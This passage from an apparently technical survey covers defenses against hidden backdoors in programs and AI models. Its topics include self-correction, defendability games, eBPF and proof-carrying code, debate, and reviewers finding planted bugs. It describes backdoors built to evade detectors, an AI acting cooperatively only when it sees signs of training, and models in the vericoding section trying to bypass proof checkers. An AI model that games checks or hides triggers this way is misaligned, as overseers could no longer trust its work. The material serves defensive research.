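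An attacker may also do something in between, such as training a backdoor to evade known detectors without proof that it is undetectable. Neither the theorems nor the experiments settle how well this works. Khilar's eight penalized models and the earlier attacks on activation-based detectors suggest that it can defeat a detector the attacker knows about. A reviewer may still catch such a backdoor with a method the attacker did not anticipate, which is some reason to keep the choice of detector secret.

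## Defenses that work without finding the trigger

Someone who runs a program mostly needs correct answers to particular requests, and often doesn't need to know whether the code contains a backdoor. For some functions, the user can get the right answer even when the input is the trigger and no efficient reviewer could detect the backdoor.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed the basic method, self-correction, in 1990. It applies to linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is f(x) = a × x, where a is a fixed number and all arithmetic is modulo 2^128, so only the last 128 binary digits are kept.

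Suppose a program P should compute f but gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, which its author chose. To find f(x), the user picks a random number r and computes

```
P(x + r) − P(r)
```

If both answers are right, the result is f(x) + f(r) − f(r) = f(x). Whatever x is, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any of the 2^128 possible inputs, so each call has a 1% chance of returning a wrong answer. The chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. The user does 15 runs, each with a fresh r, and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 runs are wrong, which has a probability below 2 in 10 billion.

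If x is the trigger, the user gets the right answer without submitting x to the program (except by coincidence) and never learns that x was special. A trigger that is a single 128-bit value makes up far less than 1% of inputs, so even one run fails with a probability of at most 2^-127. The correction is reliable because the trigger is rare, and the author made it rare so that random tests would miss it.

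The user does need to know that P is right on most inputs. One way to test this is to compare P with trusted answers on 1,000 random inputs. If P were wrong on more than 1% of all inputs, this test would miss it less than once in 20,000 attempts. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to test P without trusted answers, by checking on random inputs that P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that always multiplies by the wrong constant passes this check, so the user also checks that P(x + 1) − P(x) = a. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the user can choose any small error probability β, and the tester and corrector will each be right with probability 1 − β. In the abstract, Warmbrand promises such a pair for any function, which is too broad.

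### Which functions allow it

The method requires a function f that is random self-reducible, which means an efficient procedure can compute f(x), for any x, from the values of f at a few other inputs, each of which is uniformly random on its own.

The randomness is easy to get slightly wrong. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) gives the example of a faulty calculator. To add x and y, the user picks a random r, adds x + r and y − r instead, and takes the most common result over many repetitions. This works if the errors are scattered at random. But suppose someone has rigged the calculator to fail whenever the two numbers total 100. The substitute numbers always have the same total as the originals, so if x + y = 100, every repetition fails. If the arithmetic is modulo 1,000, only one sum in a thousand has this total, so the calculator would still look accurate. The user can fix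 the problem by shifting the two numbers by independent random amounts r and s, then subtracting the calculator's answer for r + s from its answer for (x + r) + (y + s).

Polynomials are also random self-reducible. Let f be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Alam and Saalmann describe a method that draws a random line through the point x and asks the program for its values at d + 1 other points on that line. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own. Along the line, f is a polynomial p in a single variable t, so d + 1 correct values determine it completely, including its value at x, where t = 0. For d = 2, the formula is

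```
p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3)
```

If the program errs on at most one in every 3(d + 1) inputs (here, one in nine), each run succeeds with probability at least two-thirds, and the user can make the result as reliable as they like by doing more runs.

A function whose outputs look random, such as a pseudorandom function with a secret key, has no similar property, because its values at other inputs don't help anyone predict its value at x. The payment program's rule is also too simple to benefit. Answers about random balances and amounts would help with a particular request only if the user could already compare that request's balance and amount, and then they wouldn't need the program.

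### Removing backdoors from trained models

A trained model is often accurate on average but may be wrong on inputs that an attacker chose, and self-correction was designed for this situation. In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a way to "immunize" a model while it is in use. It resembles randomized smoothing, in which the user runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Smoothing can defeat a backdoor that works by slightly changing an input, provided the model is right on most nearby inputs. But an attacker who cares about one particular input can get around smoothing by corrupting the model's answers on all the inputs near it, which barely affects overall accuracy.

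*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies random self-reducibility instead. The paper compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them, and credits the comparison to Or Zamir. The user has only query access to the suspect model and, for some methods, a supply of correctly labeled examples. The output must be accurate and nearly the same as that of a clean model defined independently of the suspect one. The user can check with a few examples that the suspect model is accurate on average, so the security assumptions concern only the data.

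Training a new model would also meet this standard, so a method is useful only if it costs less than that. Goldwasser and colleagues present methods for three kinds of data:

| The true labels are close to | What the user needs | What training from scratch needs |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits | Queries, clean examples and polynomial time | About n^(log n) steps with a known method, for functions of degree log n |
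| A linear function of n real numbers | Queries only, and their number does not depend on n | A number of examples at least proportional to n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | Queries only, and their number grows in proportion to d | A number of examples that grows like a power of n proportional to d |

The first method repairs the whole model at once. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. In a Fourier-heavy function, such as a small decision tree, every weight is either zero or at least some value τ in size. Suppose the suspect model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)^2 and a Fourier-heavy function fits the true labels equally well. Each of the model's weights is then within τ/3 of the function's. Parities with nonzero weight in the function therefore have weights of at least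 2τ/3 in size in the model, and the others have at most τ/3. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The user then discards the model and estimates the weights of those parities from clean examples, so the attacker has no influence on the result.

The other two methods correct one answer at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues pick two points on a random line through x, extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer at x, and take the median estimate over many repetitions. They do not use the formula P(x + r) − P(r) because, for real numbers in a bounded region, x + r may fall outside the region, and its distribution depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen.

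The two points must each be uniformly distributed over the region, so they can't be picked evenly along the line. Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions and x is its center. A ball with the same center and half the radius contains only 2^-100 of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt the model there without any measurable loss of accuracy. Half the points picked evenly along a radius would land in this smaller ball. The correct procedure picks points near the surface much more often.

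For linear functions of n variables, the correction multiplies the model's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to n, and the attacker can fully control the answer within that larger margin of error. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces this error growth and removes any systematic bias. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is about (nd^2)^d. Ignoring constants, that is 160,000 for 100 variables and degree 2, so the suspect model would have to be extremely precise before correction.

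The methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, either over all n-bit strings or over a bounded convex region. Photographs and sentences are far from uniformly distributed, and Alam and Saalmann leave open the question of whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way."

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Feldman, which implies that no query-based method can be much more efficient than training from scratch for every possible distribution of data. They also show that if the true labels have no structure at all, querying the suspect model helps little more than seeing the same number of random examples.

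*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) recommends repairing only models that a detector has flagged, because repairing a model that has no backdoor wastes computation and can lower its accuracy, especially when clean examples are scarce. This makes sense for backdoors that detectors can find, but it gives no protection against one designed to be undetectable.

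### Is correcting easier than detecting?

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, asked whether a defender can sometimes handle a malicious input correctly without being able to recognize it. For classification, they found that a defender who can do one can also do the other. A defender who can work out the right label can recognize a malicious input by checking whether the model's label differs. This works only if each input has one right label. If a task has many valid answers, the defender's answer and the model's may differ and both be valid.

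*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later rewrite of the paper, constructs a task of this kind. Each question has a level ℓ, and a valid answer is itself a question of level at least ℓ + √ℓ. Reaching level ℓ takes about ℓ steps of computation that nobody can do in parallel. An attacker feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions. If the developer spent S steps on training, then after about √S rounds the questions are beyond any level the developer had time to reach, and the model fails.

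The attacker encrypts the question, so the defender cannot see its level or tell it from an ordinary one. If the developer fixes both the model and its rule for flagging suspicious inputs in advance, they cannot withstand this attack. But a defender who computes after the question arrives can run about √S more steps on the encrypted data and return a valid answer, without knowing whether the question was an attack.

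The task is artificial, and the proof relies on several powerful cryptographic tools. The setting also differs from code review because the defender trained the model and has no reason to suspect a planted backdoor. Gluch and colleagues connect the result to experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when given more time to compute each answer.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study a task between reviewing a program and correcting its answers. The reviewer has the full source but waits until an input arrives, then has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game about a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all small decision trees:

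1. The attacker, who knows the reviewer's method, chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give the wrong answer on x* and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The reviewer receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

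The class is defendable if the reviewer can win with high probability. When the program has only two possible outputs, a reviewer who knows that an input is a trigger also knows that the right answer is the opposite of the program's output.

Without the random draw in step 2, the reviewer could lose even on very simple classes, such as the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the reviewer would then see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input. The attacker creates the "backdoored" function by removing the special case at x*, and nothing in the function shows that it was there.

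The game's assumptions are nearly the reverse of those behind oblivious removal:

| | Oblivious removal | The defendability game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input in question | The attacker | Chance |
| Access to the program | Queries | Full source |
| Correctly labeled examples | For some methods | None |
| Goal | An accurate answer that the attacker can't steer | A verdict on whether this input is the trigger |

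### Defending by learning

If computation is unlimited, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number d of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues prove that, even with the best strategy, the reviewer loses with probability roughly proportional to d × ε, up to one half, which is no better than guessing.

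If ε is about 1/d or more, the attacker can use only d inputs on which every pattern is possible, choose a pattern at random and then flip the answer on x*. The result is another random pattern, so the reviewer has nothing to go on. If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the reviewer can learn what the function would normally do on the input. Suppose d = 10 and ε is one in a million:

1. Draw about 200,000 random inputs and label them by running the program under review.
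2. Use a learning algorithm to predict, from these examples alone, the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times with fresh examples and take the majority prediction.
4. If the majority disagrees with the program's own answer, treat the input as a trigger.

Each batch has at most a 20% chance of including any input the attacker altered. When it includes none, the learner trains only on the original function's behavior, and the best known learner then errs on about one random input in 20,000. The reviewer has about a 0.015% chance of losing the whole game. As in self-correction, random queries rarely reach the part of the program the attacker changed.

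The learner in the general theorem takes exponential time, but the same method gives an efficient defense if some efficient algorithm can learn the class. Learning the class means usually producing, from random examples, a program that is right on nearly all inputs.

The converse fails, at least if everyone has access to a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2^n functions whose outputs are read from different parts of the table. Any two functions have different outputs on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the reviewer has nothing to detect. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table.

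### Decision trees and general circuits

Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, the reviewer can run the tree once on an input and reject that input if the path to its leaf is too long.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth t with probability 2^-t, so it ends up deeper than 30 with probability at most 1,000 × 2^-30, or about one in a million. Now suppose both the original and the altered tree send x* to leaves no deeper than 30. The two paths together test at most 60 bits, and the trees disagree on every input that matches x* on those bits, which is at least 2^-60 of all inputs. An attacker who has to change the output on a smaller fraction of inputs must therefore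 send x* to a leaf deeper than 30 in one of the trees. This is almost always the altered tree, because the attacker chose the original before x* was drawn at random.

The same effect occurs when a plain comparison between a reference field and k is written as a tree. A random request fails after two tests on average, while the trigger passes all 128.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it is based on how the program arrives at its answer. It does not extend easily to formulas made of AND and OR gates. Flagging inputs that produce rare combinations of values at some gate can miss the trigger. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, although every gate in it receives every combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. The reviewer would have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

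If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, there is no efficient defense for polynomial-size circuits in general, because an attacker can hide the change with the punctured-key construction described earlier. Christiano and colleagues note that a reviewer who also had the original key could easily detect the change, so information about how someone built a program can help when the finished program alone is not enough. It is an open question whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

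### Triggers and programs outside the theorems

A real attacker can choose the trigger instead of leaving it to chance. Whoever writes the payment program can design all of it around k, and k need not resemble an ordinary request. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their motivating application, an AI system that behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training, since those signs are not drawn at random. They are also wary of learning-based defenses in this case, because a similar learning process would have produced the behavior. They think mechanistic defenses may do better but have few examples of them.

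Self-correction works for a trigger the attacker chose freely, but it assumes the program's answer depends only on the current input. A program that remembers earlier calls could subtract r from x + r to recover x, then give wrong answers. The user can prevent this by running each call in a fresh copy with no shared memory. If the trigger is a date, the program may give wrong answers to all inputs from that day on, so randomizing the input no longer helps. The user would have to control the clock as well, or keep testing the program while it is in use.

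Majority voting is also harder to apply to code or text from a language model. Two correct programs for the same task can be completely different, so 15 honest answers may all differ. And no one knows how to replace a request such as "fix this bug" with random requests whose answers combine into the fix.

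## Restricting programs and demanding proofs from the author

Rice's theorem and the hardness of finding triggers limit a reviewer who must judge any program submitted. Most reviewers have an easier job, because they must keep out every bad program but only have to let some good ones through, so they can reject any program they can't tell is good. The author then has to write a program the reviewer can check, or supply evidence that it is good.

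### What a cautious reviewer can guarantee

Pérez-Acle states exactly when this is possible. Let P be the set of programs that obey the rule, and let O be the programs that the reviewer is obliged to admit, such as all those written in an approved style. The reviewer needs a set A of admitted programs that satisfies

```
O ⊆ A ⊆ P
```

The reviewer then admits every program in O and no forbidden program. By the admission theorem, a reviewer who always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A contains O and is contained in P. The programs that a successful reviewer admits form such a set, and conversely, the decision procedure for any such set can serve as the review. If the reviewer may keep some programs waiting forever, A need not be decidable, and it is enough that certificates can confirm every member of A.

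The theorem nearly restates the problem, but it shows that the reviewer's ability to recognize the programs in O depends on how O is chosen. If the reviewer must admit every safe program, then O = P and Rice's theorem applies again. If O contains only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, the reviewer can recognize them easily.

A simple list of forbidden operations can exclude many safe programs, more than a better checker would. Pérez-Acle generated every machine with three, four or five states and admitted only those that contained no forbidden operation. This rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, a rule that allowed only machines that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the safe three-state machines and 10.9% of the safe five-state ones.

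### The Linux kernel's verifier

Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. These programs use a restricted instruction set called eBPF. A bad memory access inside the kernel could expose the whole machine, so the kernel examines each program before running it.

The kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes two stages. The verifier first checks the program's control flow and rejects loops and unreachable instructions. It then follows the possible paths from the first instruction and records what each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could contain at each point. It tracks whether the register holds a number or a pointer to memory, its smallest and largest possible values, and any bits whose values are certain. After a test of whether a register is greater than 8, for example,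 the verifier sets the register's minimum to 9 on the branch where the test is true and its maximum to 8 on the other. It rejects a program that reads a register it never wrote to, or that uses a number as a pointer. To save time, it abandons a path when an earlier path reached the same instruction in a state that includes every possibility in the current one.

These records leave out how registers relate to each other. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program has an 800-byte buffer. Its first call writes up to 800 bytes there and returns the number written, u. Its second call starts at position u and writes at most 800 − u bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. The verifier records that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800, but not that they add up to 800, so it concludes that the second write might reach byte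 1600. *Keel* adds that a compiler can cause an accepted program to be rejected by making a small change that does not affect the program's behavior.

The verifier's method makes it reject some safe programs, but it has also had errors that could let unsafe ones through. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites several kernel patches that corrected wrong calculations of a register's range, including those for shifts and 32-bit arithmetic. A range that is too narrow can make an unsafe access look safe. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a warning from a test version of kernel 6.19 that the recorded bounds were inconsistent, although such a warning alone does not show that an unsafe program got through. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody had comprehensively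 investigated whether the verifier's guarantees are sound, and its code changes substantially in every kernel release. Researchers had proved parts of the verifier correct, including its number-tracking rules.

Even a perfect verifier would enforce only memory safety and termination. A packet filter that blocks an attacker's traffic unless the packet contains a secret value k would pass, because letting a packet through violates neither property.

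### Letting the author supply the proof

In 1997, George Necula proposed that the author of a program should send a proof of its safety along with it. He called this proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

1. The reviewer publishes a policy, such as "every write stays inside its buffer".
2. A tool on the reviewer's side reads the program and computes a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
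3. The author finds a proof of that formula by any method and sends it with the program.
4. The reviewer runs a small program, the proof checker, which confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one takes time roughly proportional to its length. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the author or the author's tools. If someone alters the program after the author has proved it safe, the tool in step 2 computes a new formula. The old proof then either fails or also proves the new formula, in which case the altered program is safe too.

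Two recent projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework and Proof-Carrying BPF, use this method when the Linux verifier would otherwise reject a program. For the buffer example, the kernel writes down the case it is worried about, which is that u is between 0 and 800 and the second write ends after byte 800. The author's side has to prove that this is impossible. The main part of the argument is short:

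```
end of second write = u + (800 − u) = 800
800 > 800 is false, so the write cannot end after byte 800
```

The complete proof has 33 steps and fills 852 bytes, mostly because 20 of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. An ordinary solver running outside the kernel finds the proof. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects got the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

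An author with something to hide can exploit bugs in the proof checker. The checker in the eBPF Certificate Framework has about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to formalize it. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong. For some kinds of proof step, the checker accepted the author's conclusion without checking it, and one step of the 33-step proof is of this kind. Other bugs made the kernel access memory outside the permitted area. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that could make the kernel accept unsafe programs.

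Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the worrying case is impossible, and that it runs in time proportional to the size of its input. The proof-checking software Lean has verified this proof. Keel rejected the forged certificates. On 1,891 other certificates, it accepted everything the old checker did, plus 16 valid ones the old checker had rejected. It also ran 1.3 times faster overall.

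Keel still depends on several components that nobody has fully verified, including the C compiler, the description of how the kernel's functions behave, and the eBPF verifier that generates the formula. If the verifier generates the wrong formula, a correct proof of it doesn't show that the program is safe. But these components stay the same from one submission to the next, so experts can spend years examining them, which they can't do for every new program.

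### A proof that there is no trigger

Memory safety would not help with the payment program, but the reviewer can choose a stronger policy, that the submission must make the same decision as the specification on every request. An honest author might submit this:

```
specification:  approve exactly when balance ≥ amount
submission:     if amount > balance, refuse; otherwise approve
```

The submission approves exactly when "amount > balance" is false, meaning balance ≥ amount. This one-line proof covers all 2^128 values of the reference field, because neither program reads that field.

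Suppose the author has planted a trigger k. Then the statement "the two programs agree on every request" is false, because they disagree on a request that contains k and asks for more than the balance. A sound proof system has no proofs of false statements, so the author can't supply a proof, however much computing power they have and however well they hid the trigger. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the submission or find k.

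| Submission | Can its author prove that it matches the specification? |
|---|---|
| Honest and readable | Yes, usually with a short proof |
| Compares the field with k | No, because the claim is false for k |
| Stores f(k) for a one-way function f | No, for the same reason |
| Honest, then obfuscated | Yes, by proving the original correct and revealing the obfuscator's random choices |
| Obfuscated, with a check against a random 256-bit constant | The claim is almost certainly true, but nobody knows a general way to prove it briefly |
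| Obfuscated, with a working trigger s | No, because the claim is false for s |

This does not contradict the theorem that an obfuscated trigger can be undetectable. That theorem applies to a reviewer who has only the program, and the last three programs in the table still look the same to such a reviewer. A proof gives the reviewer extra information that an honest author can produce and a dishonest one can't. (The obfuscator itself must preserve the program's function, which someone has to prove once.)

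The reviewer also has to reject harmless programs that nobody can prove correct, such as the one with the random constant. This is a bigger problem for neural networks than for programs that people design. People who design a program normally have a reason to think it works and can rewrite any part that is hard to prove, but a neural network's developer often can't explain why it gives the right answers.

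### What a valid proof can miss

The equivalence proof covers only which payments the submission approves, so it would not rule out the earlier payload that correctly refuses the payment and then leaks the customer's account number.

One remedy is to prevent the program from doing anything except produce output. McCann's proposed gateway does this if the program has no operations of its own for sending, saving or deleting. Its requests to the gateway are then part of its output, so a proof that the output matches the specification also covers them. McCann concedes that this guarantees enforcement of the policy but does not show whether the policy is right.

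Even without those operations, a program can leak data through timing. Suppose the program decides every request correctly, but when the reference field equals k, it delays its answer by the last two digits of the account number, in milliseconds. The program has a trigger and a payload, but a proof about its outputs remains valid. The specification could require the same number of instructions for every request, but the time a processor takes also depends on what is in its caches and what else is running. A proof that covers those effects needs an accurate model of the hardware.

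A proof also applies to only one form of the program, so a proof about the source code doesn't rule out a trigger that the compiler adds.

### How well AI systems write verified code

The oldest objection to requiring proofs is that they take far more human labor than the programs themselves. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, note that people have verified only a tiny fraction of all software for this reason. They tested whether language models can do the work in a task they call vericoding, where a model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it.

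The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 7,141 in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in most of the proof once the author has added enough hints, whereas in Lean the author has to direct the proof. Bursuc and colleagues discarded specifications that failed their quality checks. For most tasks, they then gave each of nine models five attempts, providing the error messages after each failure.

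| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues quote the last column in their abstract, but someone who uses one model should expect the lower figures. They also claim that success at a related task, adding the missing hints to Dafny programs written by someone else, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% was the score of the best model of June 2024, but the 96% is the combined score of several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, which is still a large improvement.

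All nine models are now at least a year old, so these results probably understate what current ones can do. The tasks are also small, mostly with solutions of under 100 lines, and the models failed more often when the solutions were longer. On 62 Dafny tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, no model solved more than 26%, even with ten attempts.

In two other benchmarks, VERINA (189 Lean tasks) and CLEVER (161), the model must also write the specification from an English description. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark and Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing codebase. Dalek Bench is closer to ordinary software development, where a new function depends on many others.

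Some models tried to get around the proof checker. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and the equivalent in Dafny and Verus is to assume something false, from which anything follows. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these methods by searching for the keywords and preventing the model from editing the specification. They had also expected a model to comment out the specification by opening a comment in one block and closing it in a later one, but this never happened. A reviewer who accepts proofs from an AI author needs the same precautions, including keeping their own copy of the specification and running the checker on the complete file.

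The specifications caused more trouble. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid, but they proved something other than what the original task required. The models had not cheated, because the trivial programs they found did meet the weak specifications.

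An adversarial author can also exploit a specification that looks complete. One of the benchmark's tasks is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits, least significant digit first. The specification requires only that the result consist of zeros and ones and have the right value. But extra zeros at the end of the list do not change the value, so [1], [1, 0] and [1, 0, 0] all count as 1. A program could append five zeros whenever the first number equals k, or encode a secret in the number of extra zeros, and still have a valid proof. Requiring equivalence to a reference program rules out both tricks, because it allows only one output for each input. However, somebody then has to write and check the reference program.

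### When the author's argument is informal

Many questions about code have no formal specification, so an AI author can offer only an argument in ordinary language. Debate is one proposal for checking such arguments. Two AI systems take opposite sides before a human judge, and each round narrows the dispute to one smaller claim until the judge can settle it. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system submits a code change and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The dispute narrows to a single library call and then to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

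In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which they found by testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is known not to be prime but that nobody has publicly factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and splits the claim in two:

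1. It has no such factor smaller than X.
2. It has no such factor larger than X.

An honest opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, because a quick test shows that the number is not prime. But the opponent can't tell which one without making progress towards factoring the number. The debater can keep splitting the range, and the opponent will almost always pick a part that contains no factor. A debater can split the claim "this program has no trigger" in the same way, into one claim about requests whose reference field starts with 0 and another about requests whose field starts with 1.

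Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on every step. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

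A machine checks every step of a formal proof, so a proof with one wrong step out of 10,000 fails, even if nobody knew in advance which step to check. An informal argument needs human judgment at each step, so checking all of it may take more effort than redoing the work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. The "prover" splits the claim into smaller claims, and the "estimator" gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and labels its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, and a human judges only the last claim.

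Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one part, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate is off by at most 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an error it cannot locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, some estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low average score while using a limited amount more computation than the prover.

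An honest prover is guaranteed to do well only if it can answer every smaller claim that might come up and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε, the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, errors in a few of them do not change the claim that most studies do so. That claim is 4-stable, however many studies there are.

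The definition was hard to get right. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with a different kind of probability, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and corrected the error.

Stability is hard to achieve for claims about triggers. A program is free of triggers only if it behaves correctly on every request, so a single failure disproves the claim that it has none. If a claim requires all q of its parts to be true, making one randomly chosen part false changes any given part with probability only 1/q but always makes the whole claim false. Such an argument is only q-stable, which is the least stable an argument with q parts can be.

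This greatly affects the amount of computation needed. An honest prover's guaranteed score after d rounds of splitting is 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator's work grows with the square of the precision needed to measure it. Suppose an argument has about a million steps, all of which must be right, and is split in half 20 times. Then ρ is 2, the guaranteed score is about one in two million, and its inverse square is about 4 × 10^12. Checking all million steps would take less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts.

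In the paper's example of a code change, the prover supplies many overlapping tests, so the code probably works even if the estimator doubts any one of them. That is a stable argument for ordinary correctness, but a program with a 128-bit trigger can pass all the tests. The guarantee is also only an average. Under the stated assumptions, training would produce a prover that answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, and if an author plants a trigger in one submission out of a million, that submission could fall within the fraction.

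## What reviewers of AI-written code find in practice

Most AI-written code has no formal proof, so a reviewer has to read it, run it, or both. Researchers measure how well this works by planting flaws in real programs and counting how many a reviewer finds.

### Planted bugs in source code

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Six language models hid bugs in changes to 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. All were memory-safety bugs, which let an input make the program read or write memory it should not touch. For each bug, the model that wrote it had to supply an input that crashed the altered program but not the original, and 1,088 bugs met this requirement.

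Three AI reviewers then examined the changes without seeing the crashing inputs. They could run the code and repair it. A bug counted as caught if the crashing input no longer worked on the code that the reviewer left behind. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The share that still worked after review varied widely between settings:

| What the reviewer examined | Planted bugs | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
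|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, written from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| One change, by an author who had seen the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| A history of 50 to 199 changes, some of which the author had altered | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

Part of the difficulty in the last row comes from the unaltered code surrounding the bugs. Yang and colleagues showed Sonnet 5 the same 143 bugs twice. It caught 90% of them when shown only the altered changes and the changes that depended on them, and 80% when shown the full history.

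Running the code seems to help reviewers find bugs. On the bugs in the middle row, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% when it only read the code and 94% when it also ran it. This is a correlation, and running the code may not explain the whole difference, because a reviewer that already suspects a bug is more likely to run a test.

The experiment tested only changes that contained bugs, so it did not measure how often the reviewers reject harmless ones, which makes the catch rates hard to interpret. GPT-6-Sol missed 100 bugs, but in 79 of those cases it rejected the change and then repaired the wrong part of the code. A project that discarded rejected changes would have stopped those 79 bugs too, cutting the miss rate from 9.2% to 2% or less. But under that policy, a reviewer that rejected every change would have stopped every bug.

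The reviewers also knew what kind of flaw to look for, and a crash shows clearly that a memory-safety bug is present. The payment program approves an overdraft without crashing, so these results are weak evidence about whether the same reviewers would notice its trigger.

Recent figures for human reviewers are scarce. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI coding assistant. The assistant introduced some flaws itself, and none were planted. Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that a page for updating user profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether it had further security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still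 had vulnerabilities. The sample is too small to give a useful detection rate, and the result depends as much on whether participants looked for flaws as on whether they could have found them.

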